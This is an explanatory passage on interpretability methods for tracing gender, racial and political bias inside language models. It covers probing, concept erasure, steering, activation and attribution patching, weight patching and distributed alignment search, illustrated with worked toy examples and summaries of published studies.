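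h′ = h − (w · h)w.

In a made-up case where each vector has two numbers, let h be (2, 1) and w be (0.8, 0.6). Then w · h is 2.2, and h′ is (0.24, −0.32). Now w · h′ is 0, so this probe gives the same answer for every input. A new probe may still detect gender along another direction, as the classifier did in Gonen and Goldberg's study. The researcher therefore trains a second probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than chance.

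LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the repetition with a single calculation. It makes the two groups' average activations identical while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear probe can then predict the group better than one that ignores the activations, at least on the data used for the calculation.

The researcher runs the rest of the model on the edited activations and measures the output. Suppose erasing gender reduced GPT-2's logit gap between "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that" from about 2 to 0.5. The edit might have removed information the model uses, or it might just have damaged the activations. So the researcher also removes the same number of random directions in a separate run. If the gap then stays near 1.9, the drop was specific to the directions erased in the first run. If it also falls to 0.5, the first drop is not evidence that the model uses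 gender information.

Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They erased several grammatical properties in turn and measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not indicate how much BERT's predictions depended on that property. This is the most direct evidence against ranking layers or heads by probe accuracy and assuming that the highest-ranked ones cause a behaviour.

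Random directions are a weak comparison, however. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/768 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes the activation very little. A probe's direction may account for much more. A stricter test would be to erase an unrelated property that is equally easy to decode, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.

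Erasure can also be incomplete. INLP and LEACE remove what a linear probe can read, but later layers are nonlinear and may recover the rest. If the researcher edited only a later position, attention heads can copy gender from the name again. A pronoun that doesn't change after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use gender.

Erasure may also remove too much. In the two-number example, the first number dropped from 2 to 0.24. If later layers had used that number to identify medical jobs, the edit would have removed most of the information about occupation too. This is likely in practice, because text links gender with occupation and the corresponding directions may overlap. The pronoun gap could then shrink because the edit removed the information that the person is a nurse.

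Canby and colleagues (2024) describe these two problems in terms of completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure, which compares two accuracies.) They found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. They also found that methods that erase a property were less reliable than methods that switch it to another value, for example from female to male.

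In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) say that any causal claim from probing with ablation assumes completeness. It also assumes that the information sits in a small part of the activation space, and that the change in behaviour reflects the concept under test rather than a side effect. They audited ten interpretability papers, and none had a section setting out such assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count doesn't show how common the omission is, but it suggests that readers of an erasure study should check whether it states these assumptions.

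### Probing and steering political perspective

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) probed for political ideology on the American liberal–conservative scale and also intervened on it. Their study shows how much each step adds.

They asked three chat models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the activation of every attention head. For each of the 1,024 heads in a model, they fitted a linear probe to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, using half of the politicians to fit the probe and the other half to test it. Political scientists calculate these scores from voting records, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation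 of 0.85 with the true scores, where 1 would mean the order was exactly right. More flexible probes did no better.

When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly what one would expect from picking the best of 1,024 probes on noise. This rules out luck, but the model could still have learned the politicians' scores by name from its training data. To test for this, the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions still correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant, at 0.72 to 0.80 depending on the model, so the probes had found something more general than a list of politicians.

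It generalized only partly to political parties outside the United States, where the correlation was 0.53 overall, above 0.9 for New Zealand and Australia, and negative for some other countries.

All of these results show only that the heads carry information about ideology. The claim that the models use it rests on a separate experiment. While a model wrote essays on political topics, Kim and colleagues added each probe's direction to the activation x of the corresponding head:

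x′ = x + ασθ.

Here θ is the vector of probe weights, σ scales the push to the usual variation in the head's activations, and α sets its strength. A negative α pushes the model towards liberal text and a positive α towards conservative text. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay, and on a sample of 21 essays its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten people.

The effect depended on the layer. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.54 when Kim and colleagues changed heads in layers 1 to 21, but −0.02 when they changed heads in layers 22 to 32, even though some of those later heads were among the best predictors of ideology. One head in layer 26 had the seventh-highest probe score of all 1,024. Someone going by probe accuracy alone would have listed it as a responsible component, but the intervention did not support that. The late heads may still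 contribute in ways that pushing along θ doesn't reveal, but a high probe score is not evidence that they do.

Strong pushes also damage the text. When α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent, so Kim and colleagues stayed within those limits in their main experiments. Pushing equally hard along random directions would help show how much of a change in slant depends on the political direction in particular.

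A direction that affects essays does not necessarily affect other political judgements. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) used the same method to find directions in Llama-2 and two 2024 models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. In one task, the models judged whether policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Pushing Llama-2 to the left made it label more statements as conservative, as if its own position had moved. Pushing Llama-3.1 to the left usually had the opposite effect, but this reversed when Zhang changed 32 heads rather than 16 or 64.

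In another task, the model took on a liberal or conservative persona and chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal persona almost always chose Biden, whichever way the model was pushed. With the conservative persona, a push to the right produced more votes for Biden in Llama-2 and more votes for Trump in Llama-3.1, and had little effect on Qwen. Zhang suggests that the choice of candidate may depend on other information, or that later training made the models resistant to such edits.

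These results may be mixed partly because "liberal–conservative" isn't a single concept. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that studies using one axis can confuse several concepts, so they probe along multiple dimensions.

Steering many heads at once also makes it hard to tell which of them caused the effect. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a probe accuracy of up to 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B, for a head in layer 30. Steering shifted the model's answers on a political questionnaire across all 11 wordings of the prompt. But it changed 256 heads together, a quarter of the model's total, so the shift can't be attributed to that head or any other single head.

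Steering also doesn't explain a slant the model already has. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on prompts that asked for a particular politician's views, where tracking ideology is part of the task, not a bias. They also had each model write 90 essays on divisive topics with no instruction to take a side. The probe readings averaged 0.14 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.05 for Llama-2, slightly to the right of neutral. To attribute that slant to the probed heads, researchers would have to erase the political direction while the model writes such essays, then check whether raters who don't rely on the probe find less slant.

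## How does activation patching measure a component's part in a bias?

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Erasing a direction or pushing along one can give a component an activation that the model would never produce on its own, whereas patching uses activations from real runs. The resulting combination of activations may still be one that no real prompt would produce.

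### One patch, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads make GPT-2 small favour "she" after "nurse" and "he" after "doctor". The test goes like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest, such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that".
2. Choose a metric, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" at the last position.
3. Run the model on the doctor prompt, record the metric and save every activation. This is the source run.
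4. Run the model on the nurse prompt and record the metric. This is the base run.
5. Run the nurse prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with its saved output from the source run, and let all later layers recompute.
6. Record the metric again.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for every other head, then for groups of heads, and do the whole test on many pairs of prompts.

The result for each head is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the copied activation moves:

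share moved = (patched − base) / (source − base).

If the metric is 2.0 in the base run, −1.0 in the source run and 1.1 after the patch (the last two numbers are invented), the share is (1.1 − 2.0) / (−1.0 − 2.0) = 0.3, or 30%. A share of 0 means the patch did not change the metric, and a share of 1 means the nurse prompt now gives the doctor prompt's result. Shares can be negative or exceed 1, and the shares of different heads need not add up to 1. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls the same fraction the normalised logit difference. The share becomes meaningless when the two prompts give nearly the same result, because the denominator is then close to zero.

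The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied how models react when a comment or function name contradicts the code around it. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which every change took the same number of tokens in all four of their models. For their occupation prompts, Vig and colleagues used only occupations that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps whole. But judging by Nayeem and Rafiei's counts, a study that kept only single-token first names would lose a larger share of the names associated with Black people.

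### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues divide the total effect into a part that runs through a component and a part that bypasses it. Again, y is the ratio of "he" to "she", and the source prompt is "The man said that".

natural indirect effect = y(nurse prompt, component as in the man run) / y(nurse prompt) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man prompt, component as in the nurse run) / y(nurse prompt) − 1

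Step 5 measures the indirect effect by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the component. To measure the direct effect, researchers change the prompt and keep the component as it was, which leaves only the influence that bypasses the component. "Natural" means that the component takes whatever value it had in a real run, not one fixed by the researcher. In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. This is not guaranteed in a neural network, though Vig and colleagues found that the sum came close for the heads they tested.

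The total effect in the nurse example was about 93. If copying one head doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1.0, or about 1% of the total. But the same copy would move the logit gap by 0.69 out of a total change of 4.5, or about 15%. Effects that add in logits multiply in a ratio, so a head's apparent importance can depend heavily on which measure a study reports.

### Patching gender bias in GPT-2

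The 2020 study by Vig and colleagues was the first to use mediation analysis to interpret language models. It tested attention heads and neurons in separate experiments with different prompts.

For the heads, they used sentences from the Winobias dataset, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The metric was the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". They replaced "she" with "he" in the source prompt and copied over only the pronoun's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each word. The rest of the head's computation ran as usual with the copied weights.

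Changing the pronoun raised the ratio by 25% on average in GPT-2 small, compared with 7% in a copy with random weights. Both averages exclude prompts with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. This filter kept 87 of 160 prompts for GPT-2 small, whose average without it was about 12%.

A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much larger indirect effects than the others. Vig and colleagues then built a group one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the joint effect most. Changing ten heads matched the effect of changing all 144 together, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so those 134 heads' contributions partly cancelled out.

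The three heads with the largest effects also attended to different words. One attended to the person who fits the stereotype for that pronoun, another to the words after that person, and the third to the other person.

They tested neurons on the 2,873 occupation prompts, replacing "nurse" with "man", or "doctor" with "woman". A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in the vector at the occupation word after a given layer, not a unit inside an MLP block. The largest effects were in the original token vector and the first layer. Replacing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as replacing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in those two places.

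The peak in the middle layers for heads and the peak at the start for neurons are compatible. Copying the whole vector at "nurse" before the first layer is the same as changing the word, so it must move 100% of the difference. In later layers, heads have already carried information from "nurse" to other positions, and changing the vector at "nurse" can't alter what they carried. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at the last position. Abdelsalam and colleagues found in their four models that patches mattered at the changed words in early layers, at a few intermediate words in middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in late layers. The architecture guarantees the start and end of this progression, so only the part in between is informative about a particular bias.

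Vig and colleagues also compared the joint effect of several components with the sum of their individual effects. For heads, the two differed by at most 11.3% in any size of GPT-2, which they take as a sign that heads work largely independently. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0 but the joint effect was 112.3, which they describe as synergy. Some of this synergy may come from measuring effects as a ratio. If many neurons each changed the logit gap slightly and the changes added up, individual effects with a sum of 4.0 would compound to a joint effect of about e⁴ − 1, or 54. The head effects were too small for compounding to matter much. Vig and colleagues report that their results are robust to other metrics, so compounding may not fully explain the neuron result.

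Effects were also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored the continuations. The sharp drop in neuron effects after the first layer appeared only in the GPT-2 family.

### What replacing "nurse" with "man" tests

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of source prompt determines what the experiment measures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian translation finds where it handles the language.

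Since "man" states a gender, a component with a large indirect effect in the nurse example may only pass on stated gender. The pair "nurse" and "doctor" leaves gender unstated in both prompts, so any difference in the pronoun must come from the occupation. A head that affects the pronoun with both pairs probably carries gender whether the text states it or the model infers it from a job. A component that matters only for "nurse" and "doctor" is a better candidate for where the model makes that inference.

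The Winobias sentences come closer to isolating a stereotype, because "she" could grammatically refer to either the nurse or the farmer. If the model had no stereotype about these jobs, changing "she" to "he" should make little difference to whether the sentence continues with "caring" or "screaming". Vig and colleagues point out that "he" might still make "was caring" less likely whatever jobs the sentence mentions. Even so, their results on heads are better evidence about a stereotype than their results on neurons.

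None of these pairs would reveal a constant bias. If a component adds the same push towards "he" on every prompt, its activation is the same in both runs and copying it changes nothing. The default "his" that Bushnaq and colleagues reported could be such a bias. To find the component, a researcher would have to ablate it, that is, replace its activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value.

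### Choices that change the answer

Two researchers can patch the same model for the same bias and identify different components, and one reason is that they copy activations in different directions. Suppose a hiring model lowers a score only if one part detects a woman's name and another detects an engineering job. Copying either part's activation from a run where neither feature is present into a penalised run removes the penalty, so patching in this direction identifies both parts. Copying either activation alone in the opposite direction has no effect, because the penalty requires both.

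If two parts both register the name and either is enough to trigger the penalty, copying one of them from the unpenalised run into the penalised run leaves the penalty in place, because the other still triggers it. Copying one from the penalised run into the unpenalised run creates the penalty. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, a patch that removes a behaviour shows that the activation was necessary to maintain it, and a patch that produces the behaviour shows that the activation was sufficient. Neither result implies the other, so patching in one direction is not enough to claim both.

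Even a sufficient component may depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Copying only the head's output into a run on random words doesn't restore "Prize", but copying only the neuron's activation does, because that activation already reflects the information the head copied. Someone who concluded that the neuron alone produces the completion would overlook the head.

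The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. Some studies add random noise to a word's token vector instead of swapping the word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL, on prompts about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect of the MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swaps. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

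Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already mapped the heads involved. Noise and swaps picked out different sets of these heads, and noise made a head that normally helps appear to do harm. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that have little to do with the missing information. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". After the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Bias studies can usually avoid noise, because replacing one group with another is a natural swap. Ablation raises a similar concern, because setting a component to zero may give it a value that it never normally takes.

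Zhang and Nanda advise against using raw probabilities as the metric. In one of their experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 3% before the patch, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. They therefore missed one of two heads known to lower it when they measured probability, but found both when they used the logit difference. The nurse prompt has the same problem because "he" starts at 3.1%, which leaves little room to detect a head that lowers it further. Heimersheim and Nanda add that an increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

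Someone patching the hiring models from the audits should measure the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The yes-or-no decision is a worse measure for exploring a model, because a component can contribute a lot without ever changing the decision.

A patch that damages the model tends to make all its predictions more uniform, which shrinks the logit difference between "she" and "he". This is a particular problem for research on bias, because the model would look less biased when it had only become worse at predicting text. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also checking the individual logits or log probabilities, which would show whether "he" had become more likely or "she" had only become less likely.

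Finally, the result depends on which word the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found only one of the three main heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. In a hiring prompt that contains a name, a pronoun and a women's college, a researcher could change any of these, and each choice is likely to identify a somewhat different set of heads.

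### Patching the three toy models

Patching can distinguish the three scoring models that no input-output study could tell apart. An applicant with q = 1 scores 1 if they are in the penalised group (n = 1) and 2 if they are not (n = 0). The base run has n = 1 and the source run has n = 0, so a patch that removes the penalty raises the score from 1 to 2.

| Activation copied from the n = 0 run | Model A | Model B | Model C |
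|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Part 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Part 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both parts | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In model A, part 1 accounts for the whole penalty and its share is 100%.

In model B, part 1 writes −3 and part 2 writes +2 for this applicant. Copying part 1 removes the −3 and leaves the +2, so the score overshoots to 4 and the penalty of 1 becomes a bonus of 2. Part 1's share is 300% and part 2's is −200%. Reporting only the largest positive share would hide that part 2 cancels most of a larger bias.

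In model C, copying part 1 doesn't change the penalty, because part 1 now writes 0 instead of −1 but part 2 recomputes and writes −1 in its place. Copying part 2 doesn't change it either, because part 2 writes 0 in both runs. Both parts therefore have a share of 0%, yet copying them together removes the penalty. Reversing the direction of copying doesn't help, because part 2 also cancels any penalty that a researcher introduces through part 1.

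*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation that if patching doesn't change the output, the relevant information was elsewhere. Model C is a counterexample. In the unpatched run, part 1 alone writes the penalty.

### Self-repair

Real models contain something like model C. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They found this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of the network during training. Later studies of the subject include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

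The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from the Hydra study. If a head adds 1.0 to the gap between "she" and "he", and later layers make up 0.7 of the loss, patching the head will change the gap by only 0.3. Most studies would still detect such a head, but they would rank it too low. It could also miss a cutoff like Zhang and Nanda's, which counts a head only if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average.

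McGrath and colleagues also found a counterpart to model B. MLP blocks in late layers tended to lower the logit of the most likely word. After "The nurse said that", such a block might lower the logit of "she", so removing it would make the bias look worse even though the block did nothing to create it.

Researchers can address self-repair by patching components in groups, but there are too many groups to try them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and more than 700 trillion sets of ten. Vig and colleagues instead built up a group one head at a time, adding the head that increased the effect most at each step. In a large network, that search could easily overlook a pair like the one in model C, because neither part has any effect unless the other is patched too. Knowledge of the architecture can narrow the choice. For example, a researcher who suspects a head in layer 9 could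 patch it together with each head in later layers, since only those heads can be affected by the change.

A patching result for a group of components doesn't carry over to the individual components. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects. They recommend patching single layers first and interpreting any joint result as a property of the whole group.

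### Following one connection

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation. Path patching tests a single connection by sending the copied activation to only one chosen component, while all the others still read the original.

To apply it to model C, we send the copied value of part 1 directly into the score, while part 2 still reads the original −1 and writes 0. The score rises to 2, a share of 100%, whereas an ordinary patch gave 0%. The difference is the compensation by part 2, so comparing the two results directly tests for self-repair.

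Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda say look identical under ordinary patching. In one, a head affects the pronoun only through a later MLP block. In the other, the head affects the pronoun through a direct connection to the output, while the MLP block reads the same head and strengthens or weakens its signal.

The drawback is again the number of tests. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so there are more than 11,000 pairs in which an earlier component can feed a later one.

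### Estimating patches from gradients

Even ordinary patching becomes expensive for small components. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and patching each of them once for all 2,873 occupation prompts would take about 106 million runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

M is the metric, a is the component's activation in the base run, and a′ is its activation in the source run. The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast M changes with small changes to each number in a. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, produces the gradients for all components. Each pair of prompts therefore takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however many components there are.

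The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Attention can break this assumption. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the weight on "nurse" is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) for some score s. At s = 6 the weight is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.0025. If s is −6 in the source run, the estimated change is −12 × 0.0025, or −0.03, but the true change is −0.995, because the head has almost entirely stopped attending to "nurse".

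*AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as one of two causes of missed components, and corrects for it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. The other cause is that large positive and negative effects can cancel, leaving an estimate near zero that small errors easily distort. Randomly dropping parts of the network from the backward pass keeps these effects from always cancelling. As a final check, the paper recommends exact patches on random groups of low-scoring components, which puts a statistical limit on how much the estimates have missed.

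Estimates can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large. The fast method can still have the advantage stated in the title, because finding a circuit mainly requires a good ranking. But a claim that a head accounts for 30% of a bias also requires the size of the effect to be accurate.

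Two papers try to correct the estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to the curvature of the metric and a smaller part to higher-order terms. The curvature can be estimated with one further calculation per component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2. If errors are this concentrated in bias studies too, a researcher could estimate every component's effect with gradients, then run exact patches on the few components whose estimates are doubtful. Researchers should in any case run exact patches on the components they name as responsible for a bias.

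### Activations and the weights behind them

Suppose an MLP block at the token "nurse" adds the information "female" to the residual stream, and an attention head then copies it to the last position. Patching that head could shift the output by the full difference between "nurse" and "doctor", even though the association between nurses and women is in the MLP block's weights.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, argue that activation patching has a general limitation: a component can look important because it gathers or amplifies signals that other components computed. Their alternative is to copy weights between two models with the same architecture, one of which shows a behaviour more strongly. The researcher gives both models the same prompt, copies one component's weights from the stronger model into the weaker one, and measures how much of the behaviour transfers.

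They tested this on instruction following, using pairs of models from before and after training to follow instructions. In their main example, the instruction was to answer in capital letters. They found a direction in the residual stream that represented the instruction and measured how much of it a transplant restored, rather than measuring the text directly. This direction was reliable for only six of the tasks in their benchmark, so they limited the study to those.

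In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supplied the top 20 heads, and on average about a third of those neurons were among the ones weight patching had found. This fits their interpretation that early neurons produce the signal and the heads collect and route it. However, the overlap is only partial, and they describe the neurons only as candidates for the source.

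Sun and colleagues did not study bias. To apply their method to the nurse example, a researcher would need a second model with the same architecture and a weaker stereotype, perhaps a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on balanced text. If moving the MLP block's weights from the original into this copy brought the stereotype back, while moving the head's weights did not, that would be good evidence that the block computes the association. The result would still depend on which two models were compared. If the extra training had left the association in place and only taught a later layer to suppress it, the stereotype would return when the researcher moved that later layer's weights, because that is where the two models differ.

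## Can a bias be traced to a direction or feature inside a layer?

Heads and neurons are the units that a transformer's design provides, but nothing in training gives each of them a single job. Suppose a model records two facts about a person, gender (g) and whether the job is medical (m), each as 1 or −1, and two neurons combine them:

neuron 1 = g + m

neuron 2 = g − m

Both neurons respond to both gender and occupation. Their activations are (2, 0) for a female nurse (g = 1, m = 1) and (0, −2) for a male nurse (g = −1, m = 1). Copying neuron 1 from the male nurse's run into the female nurse's run gives (0, 0), which erases both gender and occupation. The two still have separate directions, with gender along (1, 1) and occupation along (1, −1). Copying only the part of the activation along (1, 1) turns (2, 0) into (0, −2), which changes the gender and leaves the occupation unchanged.

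Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated concepts polysemantic. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave up on editing a biased classifier neuron by neuron because they could interpret almost none of the neurons involved. Attention heads may be no better as units of analysis, since the pieces of attention weights that Bushnaq and colleagues found typically spanned several heads.

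### Searching for a subspace

Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, uses training to find a subspace worth patching. The patch combines the activation h from the base run with the one from the source run:

h′ = P⊥h(base) + Ph(source).

P keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. For a single direction u of length 1, Ph is (u · h)u. In the nurse example, u is (0.71, 0.71).

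To find a subspace for the race that a name suggests, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Pair a base applicant with a source applicant who has a different name and different qualifications.
2. Put the source applicant's name on the base applicant's qualifications, run the model, and record its answer, y.
3. Run the original base prompt, but at one layer and position replace the part of the activation inside the subspace with the same part from the source run.
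4. Adjust the subspace so that the patched run becomes more likely to answer y, and repeat over many pairs.

The search therefore looks for the subspace S that minimises

−Σ log q(y | patch in S),

where q is the probability of y in the patched run and the sum covers all pairs. The source applicant needs different qualifications because a subspace that contained grades would then import the wrong grades, and the patched run would often miss y.

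Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the patched run answers y. At 100%, editing the subspace would always have the same effect on the decision as changing the name. This objective doesn't use race labels, so the search finds whatever about a name changes the decision, which could include the social class or age that the name suggests.

### A race subspace in two small models

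In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) applied the method to Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, small open models from Google and Meta. The models decided whether to admit applicants to one of 20 universities or hire them for one of 40 kinds of job. Each prompt gave a name and a few qualifications, such as grades and the number of strong recommendation letters, and asked for a yes or no.

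At the last position of the prompt, accuracy for Gemma's admissions decisions started at chance in the earliest layer, reached about 54% by layer 5 and rose to 85% at layer 10 of 18. For hiring, it peaked at 84% in layer 12. At the name itself, accuracy reached only 66%, possibly because names of different lengths misalign the tokens. LLaMA's best accuracy was between 72% and 74%.

The model predicts its answer from the last position, so a subspace there need not represent race. It would meet the training objective equally well if it held only how much the name counts for or against the applicant. The "race subspaces" are also large, with 500 of the 2,048 available dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA.

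To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of each activation inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races. To measure the bias, they gave each set of qualifications a White, a Black, a Latino and an Asian name and computed the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no). Their bias score is 100 times the average of these standard deviations, so it ranges from 0 to 50. Gemma's original score of 13.54 in admissions means that the name changed the decision for roughly 27% to 31% of the profiles. Opposite reversals don't cancel out in this score, as they can in an average gap, but it also counts differences between names that have nothing to do with race.

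| Model and task | Bias score before | Bias score after averaging | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.00 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.31 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | +1.05 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | −12.50 |

The 57% and 38% reductions that Nguyen and Tan report for Gemma are relative changes in this score, not in acceptance rates. Before the edit, Gemma admitted 62.00% of applicants with White names and 49.75% of those with Black names, a gap of 12.25 percentage points. After the edit, it admitted 57.50% and 62.75%, a gap of 5.25 points in favor of applicants with Black names.

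LLaMA's preferences reversed more sharply. In hiring, its acceptance rate for Asian names fell from 83% to about 20%, while the rate for White names rose from 50% to 84.5%. As in toy model B, something outside the subspace may have been counteracting it, or the subspace may have mixed race with other information needed for the decision.

Nguyen and Tan also removed the whole subspace. In admissions this cut Gemma's score to 2.60. In hiring it produced a perfect 0.00, but only because Gemma rejected everyone. Removing a random subspace of 500 dimensions had the same result in both tasks, so a score of zero can mean just that the edit broke the model. Gemma also scored zero by rejecting every applicant when the prompt included a sentence disavowing affirmative action.

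The subspace transferred poorly to new settings. Nguyen and Tan took the one they had trained on admissions and applied it elsewhere:

- In hiring, averaging cut the score from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised acceptance by 4.25 points. They count this as a success, but removing a random subspace did nearly as well, with a score of 3.95 and a rise of 5.69 points.
- When the admissions prompt listed the same facts as bullet points, the score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but acceptance fell by 37 points, to almost nothing.
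- When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.32 to 4.83. Averaging the entire activation brought it to 5.05, so the subspace contributed little.

A subspace trained on the bullet-point format worked somewhat better on ordinary sentences, where the bias score fell from 10.94 to 6.44 and acceptance barely changed. None of the transfers worked with LLaMA. In one, the bias score fell to zero because the model accepted everyone.

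These results support the claim that in Gemma, for the prompts used in training, part of the activation at the last position affects decisions in much the same way as the applicant's name. They don't establish that the model has one representation of race that it uses across tasks.

### Directions that work for the wrong reason

A patch can reproduce the effect of changing a name even if the model never uses the patched direction in ordinary runs. To see how, suppose an activation consists of three numbers, a, b and c, and n is 1 for applicants from a penalised group and 0 for everyone else:

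- a = n, but no later component reads it.
- b = 0 for every applicant, although later layers would subtract 2b from the score.
- c = n, and later layers subtract it from the score.

The score is 2q − 2b − c, and on real prompts c alone causes the penalty. Patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between a and b, nevertheless removes it. A penalised applicant's activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (0, 0, 0), so the patched activation is (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the score becomes 2q + 1 − 1 = 2q. Swapping the source and the target creates the penalty. The direction therefore has an interchange accuracy of 100%, although it leaves out c. This happens because a differs between the groups, so the patch moves b to a value that it never has on a real prompt.

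Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 as an interpretability illusion, in which a patch activates a dormant pathway. One way to detect it is to split the direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't. In the example, copying a alone changes nothing because no component uses it, and copying b alone changes nothing because b is 0 in both runs. Copying c alone moves the whole penalty.

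Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition is too broad, since it can also rule out explanations that most researchers would find intuitive. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues had found in practice resulted from how that team trained and evaluated its subspaces. The first point seems right for information that a model spreads over many neurons, because a direction that tracks it well may include parts that later layers ignore. But the arithmetic above is still possible even if both points hold, so high interchange accuracy alone can't show that ordinary runs use the subspace.

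*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps between activations and concepts, but the theory behind it, causal abstraction, does not require linearity. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm. It also reports 100% interchange accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

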